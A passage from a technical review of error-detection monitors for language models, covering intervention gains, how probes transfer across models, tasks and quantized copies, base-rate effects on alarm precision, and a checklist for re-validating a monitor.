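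With the best of 32 sampled interventions for each alarm, false claims fell by 58%. Of those 58 points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims without any alarms, and 13 came from the interventions fixing or retracting claims. The other 35 came from later text, where the model made fewer false claims once the answer contained a correction or retraction.

The direct repairs were much less reliable than the total suggests. The monitor's precision was 85% and its recall was 56%. Of the false claims that the monitor caught, the trained model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. Out of 100 false claims, the system therefore corrected about 12, retracted 20, mishandled 24 and missed 44.

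The 58% figure needs some qualification as a count of errors removed:

- Retractions warn the reader but don't supply a right answer, so part of the gain resembles abstention.
- Answers with interventions contained fewer claims, 59.1 on average compared with 63.6, so the model avoided some errors by claiming less.
- The figure counts only false claims. About 15% of the alarms hit true ones, and the reduction doesn't reflect any harm to those.
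- Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the results with much the same setup that had labeled the training data. Prasad and colleagues audited the labels by hand, but systematic grading mistakes could still favor the method.

The untrained model with the same monitor and inserted interventions achieved a reduction of about 31%, so roughly half of the effect doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning. The number of extra tokens grows with the number of alarms, since each alarm can require 32 short samples. Repeated interventions occasionally pushed the model so far from its normal text that the rest of the answer became incoherent.

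### Conditions for a gain

The methods with clear gains all added information that the first attempt lacked. A compiler reports a specific fault, a vote adds independent attempts, and training on graded corrections teaches the model how to respond to an alarm. Merely telling the model to check again adds no such information, and neither does using a probe that mostly detects hard questions to choose between two answers.

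The harm done by a false alarm matters as much as the quality of the signal. DeepConf can use a weak score because a false alarm removes only one vote among many. A program that warns a model about its only answer needs a much more precise monitor. For Mistral-7B, even 80% precision would have been slightly too low.

Retrying also helps only if the model can solve the problem at least some of the time. A developer can check this before building anything by sampling each failed question ten times and counting how many questions the model ever answers correctly. If it never answers a question correctly, another attempt mostly wastes tokens, and it is better to abstain or pass the question to a stronger model or a person.

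Testing a retry policy takes more questions than testing the monitor, because few alarms change the result. In the invented example, retrying rescued 21 answers and broke 8 out of 1,000 questions. This would be fairly convincing evidence that retrying helps, since a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. With 200 questions, the same rates would give about four rescued answers and two broken ones, too few to tell whether retrying helps.

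Evaluations should also compare the retry with a majority vote that uses the same number of tokens. A program could combine the two by sampling extra solutions only after an alarm, which Ettifouri and colleagues propose but haven't tested. If it sampled four extra solutions in the 22.6% of cases where their monitor raised an alarm, it would generate about 1.9 solutions per problem on average, compared with five for voting on every problem. The share of voting's 15-point gain that remained would depend on how many of the questions that voting fixes also raise an alarm.

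## Moving a monitor to another model or task

A monitor that works on one model or task can fail on another in three ways. Its scores may stop ranking wrong answers as riskier than right ones, its threshold may produce a different false-alarm rate, or its response to an alarm may start to do more harm than good. AUROC measures only the ranking. In published tests, the ranking mostly holds after small changes in model or task but weakens after large ones. The threshold can be far off even when the ranking holds, and intervening can stop being worthwhile simply because the new model makes fewer mistakes.

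### Checking one model's text with another

Obeso and colleagues trained an adapted probe for each of five models, then used each probe on long answers written by the other four. A probe's AUROC on these answers was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its result on answers from its own model. Each probe still ran on the model it was trained on, and that model had to read the other model's answer for the probe to score it. Checking a new model this way therefore means running two models instead of one.

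Probes on larger models did better on every model's text, although their larger adapters may explain part of this. All the probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because a smaller model lacks the knowledge to check it. Errors are therefore harder to detect when a small open model checks a large commercial one.

Labeled answers are easier to reuse. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe for Mistral-Small-24B on answers by Llama-3.1-8B, and the probe's AUROC was within 0.02 of that of a probe trained on Mistral's own answers.

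### Moving the probe itself

A probe's weights have no meaning in another model's hidden states, which may not even have the same length. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, tested a way to translate them. They ran 600 unlabeled sentences through both models and computed the rotation R that best lines up the two sets of hidden states. A probe with weights w_A on the first model then becomes

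w_B = R w_A

on the second. They tried this on all 30 ordered pairs of six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters.

The simplest probe, whose weights are the average hidden state of one class minus the average of the other, transferred best. It kept 94% to 99.5% of its advantage over chance when detecting properties of the prompt, such as whether a request is unsafe, and 86% when detecting whether a statement is true.

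Translation worked less well when the label depended on the model's behavior, such as whether the model would change its answer to match a user's stated bias. On that task, a logistic probe trained on the model itself reached an AUROC of 0.82, while a translated one reached 0.62. The simpler probe fell from 0.78 to 0.71. Nearly all of the simpler probe's loss came from prompts where the user's bias pointed to the wrong answer, because the models rarely changed their answers on the same prompts.

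A label for whether a model's own answer is right also depends on the model. Alpman and Altun didn't test such a label, but it would cause the same problem if two models got different questions wrong. Translating a probe also saves little labeling. On their four main tasks, a translated probe was about as good as a new one trained on at most 57 labeled examples, and they recommend retraining whenever the original training texts are available.

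### From one kind of question to another

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained the same simple kind of probe on trivia questions, using the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. They then tested it on other subjects without retraining. For comparison, they trained a classifier on the same questions using only a separate model's embedding of each question. The table gives the range of AUROC across six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters.

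| Test questions | Probe on hidden states | Classifier on question text |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (same source as training) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Grade-school word problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

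The text classifier was usually slightly better on trivia. A developer who tested only on trivia would have chosen it, and it would have done much worse on most other questions. The probe seems to have learned something about the model's knowledge, not only which topics are hard. What it learned doesn't help with word problems, where both methods were close to chance.

Despite this failure, factual probes can work on mathematics. Obeso and colleagues trained probes on false names and dates, and these probes also worked on math solutions. They ran on every token of the solution, whereas the trivia probe ran only on the question. A mistake in a calculation may leave signs in the text that no one could have predicted from the question.

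Longer answers are a separate obstacle. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on trivia scored about 0.10 AUROC lower on long text than probes trained on long text, and more trivia examples didn't close the gap. When both were tested on trivia, the probes trained on long text came within 0.05 of those trained on trivia. A developer can therefore save labeling effort by reusing long-text labels for short answers, but not the other way round.

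Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, tested such changes on a larger scale, with more than 2,000 probes on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They measured ranking with the prediction-rejection ratio:

PRR = (A_score − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random).

Here A is the area under a curve that shows the average quality of the remaining answers as the program discards the riskiest ones. A PRR of 1 means the ranking is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than discarding at random. The table shows the paper's most robust kind of probe, a small neural network that reads the middle layer's activations, averaged over the tokens of the answer.

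| Training data | Short answers, Llama | Short answers, Gemma | Long answers, Llama | Long answers, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Many other datasets | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
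| No training (probability of the answer) | 0.57 | 0.64 | −0.01 | −0.10 |

On short answers, the probability the model assigns to its whole answer beats this probe in every row except the first on Llama. This probability needs no training, so it can't overfit to a dataset. On long answers, no method in the table works well outside the training data.

Stacey and colleagues' long-answer results look worse than those of Obeso and colleagues, whose probes did as well on unfamiliar medical questions as on their own test set. But Obeso and colleagues kept the same task in their medical test, finding false entities in long text, and their probes had several times as much training data. Stacey and colleagues moved between tasks such as answering questions and summarizing articles, and gave each whole answer one score. Their results also depended on how the test answers were labeled. The long-answer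 result for the Llama probe trained on many other datasets rose from 0.03 to 0.14 when a language model graded the answers, rather than an automatic comparison with a reference text.

Some design choices affected performance much more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. Reading the last layer instead of a middle one lowered the PRR from 0.58 to 0.52 on familiar data, but from 0.27 to 0.06 on unfamiliar data. Many published probes, including those of Obeso and colleagues, read a layer near the end. A developer who expects the questions to change should also test a middle layer.

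Stacey and colleagues also combined the two signals, giving more weight to the answer's probability the further a question was from the training data. On short answers, this kept the PRR between 0.57 and 0.67 in every setting. Their method ranks all the test answers against one another, so a live monitor would need a stored set of earlier scores for comparison.

Code gives similar results. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had two models write programs and then judge them with a single "Yes" or "No". They trained probes on the hidden state just before that word. The table shows the AUROC for predicting whether a program passes its tests, for probes trained on programs in the same language and for probes trained on programs in a different one.

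| Model and signal | Same language | Different language |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, probe | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, probability of "Yes" | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| gpt-oss-20b, probe | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| gpt-oss-20b, probability of "Yes" | 0.70 | 0.69 |

After the change of programming language, the probe on gpt-oss-20b did no better than the probability of "Yes". Much of the remaining performance came from recognizing hard problems. Among programs for the same problem in an unfamiliar language, every method had an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.64.

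A probe that predicts whether the model's own verdict was right transferred less well. On Qwen3-Coder-30B, its score fell from 0.76 to 0.67 in a new language and to about 0.5 on a different set of programming tasks. Campos and colleagues also tried a probe that reads only six dimensions of the hidden state, chosen because swapping them between two programs swaps the model's verdicts. In a new language, this probe scored 0.73 on Qwen3-Coder-30B but had no advantage on gpt-oss-20b.

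The same method can also transfer well on one model and fail on another. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) moved correctness probes between three datasets without retraining. It measured how much more accurate each probe was than always guessing the more common result. The Llama probe kept 81% of this margin, while the Gemma and Qwen probes did worse than that guess on average. *OpenHalDet* (2026), which compares 16 detectors, also reports large differences between tasks and between models.

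Results are more encouraging for small changes. In *Legible Failures* (2026), probes trained once kept an average lead of 0.10 over the model's own confidence when the test used new vocabulary, new filler text or more distractions. The lead was positive on all six models, and on five of them when the test combined two changes. These tests only changed the details of one synthetic task.

Probes that predict which option a model will choose may transfer more easily than probes that predict whether it is right. Goodfire trained probes of the first kind on a general multiple-choice exam and applied them to hard science questions. On DeepSeek-R1, the probes' accuracy was 67.8% both with and without further training on 19 science questions. A monitor using such a probe would predict the model's answer, but not whether that answer is right.

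### Fine-tuned and compressed copies

Developers often adapt a model by training it further, or compress it by storing its weights with fewer bits (quantization). Both leave the size of the hidden state unchanged, so the old probe will still run, even if it no longer detects errors accurately.

Further training is the larger risk. *Represented but misread* (2026) moved probes for a text's authorship between base models and their finished versions. The probes worked almost as well when they read positions within the text. At the position where the model forms its answer, they transferred only partly, and hardly at all for one model on newspaper text. An error monitor may transfer more like these answer-position probes, since it reads the tokens of an answer as the model forms it. *NeuroFilter* (2026), which uses probes to block attempts to extract private data, found that probes on some later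 layers still worked after fine-tuning, but most did worse. It recommends retraining the probes because doing so takes few resources.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a better outcome for probes that detect harmful requests, after a base model was trained to imitate a reasoning model. But the labels for those probes stay correct after training because they describe the request, which doesn't change. An error monitor's labels can become wrong for the new version, because further training can change which questions the model gets right.

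Compression disturbs the hidden states less. In *DECK* (2026), the last-layer hidden states of a 4-bit and a 16-bit copy of Llama-3-8B had an average cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means the same direction. Separate probes on the two copies gave the same result. But compression can still change the error rate. In *Compress and Forget* (2026), three models had to recall information despite interference from similar items. At high interference, questions that only the 16-bit copy got right were between 2.6 and 20 times as common as questions that only the 4-bit copy got right. A probe could therefore rank answers equally well on both copies and still need a new threshold.

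### When wrong answers become rarer

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how often the model is wrong:

precision = e × recall / [e × recall + (1 − e) × false-alarm rate],

where e is the share of wrong answers. Take a monitor with 70% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, and suppose that both stay the same from model to model.

| Wrong answers per 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
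|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 350 | 50 | 88% |
| 200 | 140 | 80 | 64% |
| 50 | 35 | 95 | 27% |
| 10 | 7 | 99 | 7% |

The ranking is equally good in every row. But a user who learned to trust the alarms on the first model would be misled by most of the alarms on the third. To keep 88% precision with 50 wrong answers, the monitor would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 10% to about 0.5% without losing recall.

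*Grounding Probes* (2026) shows a drop of this kind in real data. Its probe uses one model to read other models' answers and flags claims that the source text doesn't support. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.76 overall but 0.40 on two models with unsupported claims in about 10% of their answers. The rarity of errors in those answers could explain much of the gap. The invented monitor's F1 would fall from 0.78 to 0.54 if the share of wrong answers fell from 50% to 10%.

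The monitor's probabilities shift as well. Suppose the monitor was calibrated on a model that gets half its answers wrong, and it assigns an answer a 70% risk of error. The odds of an error are then 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. On a model that gets 5% of its answers wrong, the starting odds are 0.05/0.95, or 0.053, instead of 1. The odds for this answer become 2.33 × 0.053 = 0.12, a risk of about 11%. A penalty of λ = 3 puts the cutoff at a 25% risk, so the monitor should stop this answer on the first model and let it through on the second. On the monitor's original scale, the cutoff moves from 0.25 to about 0.86.

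This correction assumes that the scores of right answers have the same distribution on both models, and that those of wrong answers do too, which is often false. Alpman and Altun set a threshold for 5% false alarms on safe prompts from one dataset and applied it to safe prompts from another. The false-alarm rate was 31% for translated probes and 27% for probes trained on the target model, so most of the increase came from the new prompts rather than the new model. When they reset the threshold on safe prompts from the second dataset, the rate returned to about 5%, and the translated probes still caught 81% of the unsafe prompts.

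The rate can also move in the other direction. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), a threshold that flagged 10% of tokens in ordinary text flagged 3.8% in answers full of numbers and 12.7% in chat instructions. The guarantees for thresholds don't cover these changes because they hold only if the data stay the same. The timing of alarms can change too. In the repetition study by De Negri and colleagues, the typical alarm came before the loop on two models but after it on Mistral-7B.

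### When intervening stops helping

In the earlier example, retrying began to break more answers than it rescued when wrong answers fell from 200 to 50 per 1,000. It rescued about 5 and broke 9 or 10. For retrying to break even on the more accurate model, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 5.5% with no loss of recall. Withholding the flagged answers instead would remove 35 wrong and 95 right ones, which helps only if a wrong answer does more than 2.7 times as much harm as a right one does good. On the model with 500 wrong answers, the threshold is 0.14 times.

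The rescue and break rates also change between models. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, the critic, to predict whether an agent (a model that works through a task in steps) will fail. After an alarm, the program undoes the agent's last action and lets it try again. The table shows the success rates without and with the critic on HotpotQA's research questions and on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. The AUROC comes from held-out question-answering tasks.

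| Agent's model | Critic's AUROC | HotpotQA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.98 | 57.0% → 54.7% | 5.8% → 6.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.97 | 70.3% → 68.7% | 14.7% → 15.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 0.90 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 16.1% → 15.8% |

The critic was slightly less accurate on MiniMax-M2.1, but that can hardly explain a loss of more than 25 points. On HotpotQA, nearly all the damage came from alarms in the first two steps, when the agent was often already heading toward a correct answer. Undoing one action could make the agent abandon that answer and start an unnecessary search, which set off more alarms.

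Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem. On Qwen3-8B, the best of six thresholds still left the success rate 3 points lower than with no critic. Interrupting at random, equally often, gave a success rate of 49%, compared with 51% for the critic in the same test. Even a perfect trigger would have added only 4 to 8 points across the three models, while choosing perfectly between two complete attempts would have added 7 to 11.

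Vasudev and colleagues propose a small trial before deployment. It runs the same tasks with and without the intervention and measures three shares: p, the tasks that fail without it; r, the failures that it turns into successes; and d, the successes that it turns into failures. The intervention helps when

p > d / (r + d).

The rates r and d cover all failures and all successes, respectively, while the rescue and break rates above cover only the flagged ones, so r and d already reflect how often the critic raises an alarm. In a trial of 50 household tasks with Qwen3-8B, r was about 12% and d about 56%, which puts the break-even failure rate at 82%. The agent failed about 89% of the time, which implied a gain, and the full test of 202 tasks showed a small one.

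But fifty tasks is a small sample. At an 89% failure rate, only five or six of them succeed without the critic, so the estimate of d depends on those few. A trial on an accurate model has the opposite problem, because it contains few failures to rescue.

A monitor needs the same trial on compressed copies of a model. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) tested one controller on two copies of a model, with 100 grade-school math problems each. The controller corrected 10 wrong answers and made 4 correct answers wrong on the 4-bit copy, compared with 11 and 7 on the 16-bit copy. Neither gain is distinguishable from chance, and the controller used 28% more tokens.

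### What the tests leave out

Most of these tests leave out the largest commercial models, which are more accurate than the small open ones. The base-rate example suggests that a monitor with the same recall and false-alarm rate would be less useful on these larger models, but their hidden states might also give a clearer signal. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found the strongest and most consistent signal in the largest of their six models. Because they tested only one model of that size, the result only hints that the signal improves with size.

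Google has put probes into Gemini that look for misuse in users' prompts, such as requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). This shows that probes can run at scale in a large commercial model, but not that they can predict wrong answers, which depend on what the model knows rather than on what the user asked. Google also found it difficult to move probes from short inputs to long ones. Alpman and Altun had the same problem with planted instructions, where the AUROC of probes trained on short text fell to between 0.72 and 0.76 on documents of about 4,000 tokens.

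Monitors remain largely untested on long agent tasks. Vasudev and colleagues limited their agents to 15 actions and three interventions per task. An agent that works for hours gives a monitor many more chances to raise a false alarm, and an early interruption can spoil much more work.

Users of commercial models usually can't read the hidden states. They can instead run the finished text through an open model, as Obeso and colleagues and *Grounding Probes* do, but this takes extra computation and works less well on text from larger models. Software for running models has also begun to include checks. vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* describes a tool that flags unsupported claims token by token before the text reaches the user. Checking a claim against a supplied document is easier than judging it without a source.

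### Re-validating a monitor on a new model

1. **Collect fresh labeled answers.** Have the new model answer questions from its intended use, with the same prompt, precision and sampling settings as in deployment. If 5% of its answers are wrong, 1,000 answers contain about 50 errors, and a measured recall of 70% could be anywhere from roughly 57% to 83%. A more accurate model needs a larger set.
2. **Split the answers by question.** Keep all answers to one question, including translations and rewordings, in the same part of the data. Campos and colleagues did this across programming languages, so no problem appeared in both training and testing. Hold out at least one whole subject to see what happens on unfamiliar questions.
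3. **Compare the old probe with a new one.** Train the new probe on the fresh labels, and include token confidence and answer length in the comparison. A few hundred examples may be enough for a first attempt. The trivia probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues worked well with 160 and reached full performance with about 2,560.
4. **Set a new threshold.** Use right answers from the new model that played no part in training, and check the false-alarm rate on a further set. Report it separately for each subject with enough answers.
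5. **Run the monitor without acting on its alarms.** Let every answer finish, and record where each alarm came. Then label a random sample of answers with alarms and another of answers without. The second sample has to be large, because missed errors are rare. With 70% recall, a 10% false-alarm rate and 5% wrong answers, only about 5 of 300 answers without an alarm would be wrong.
6. **Test the intervention on a random half of the alarms.** Compare the final answers in the two halves to see how many the intervention rescues and breaks. Continue until there are enough changed answers to tell a gain from chance, even if that takes far more than 50 tasks.
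7. **Set a schedule for repeating the tests.** Repeat them after any change to the model, its precision, its instructions or the mix of questions, and at fixed intervals otherwise. Between the full tests, keep labeling a small random sample.

The labels in the last step are necessary because a steady alarm rate can hide a failing monitor. Some systems adjust their own threshold to keep the alarm rate constant. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) points out that this also hides slow faults, because the threshold moves as the model gets worse and the alarm rate stays on target. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) offers a continuous test for changes in calibration, but its alarm can also mean that calibration has improved. Someone still has to check the answers to find out whether calibration got better or worse.
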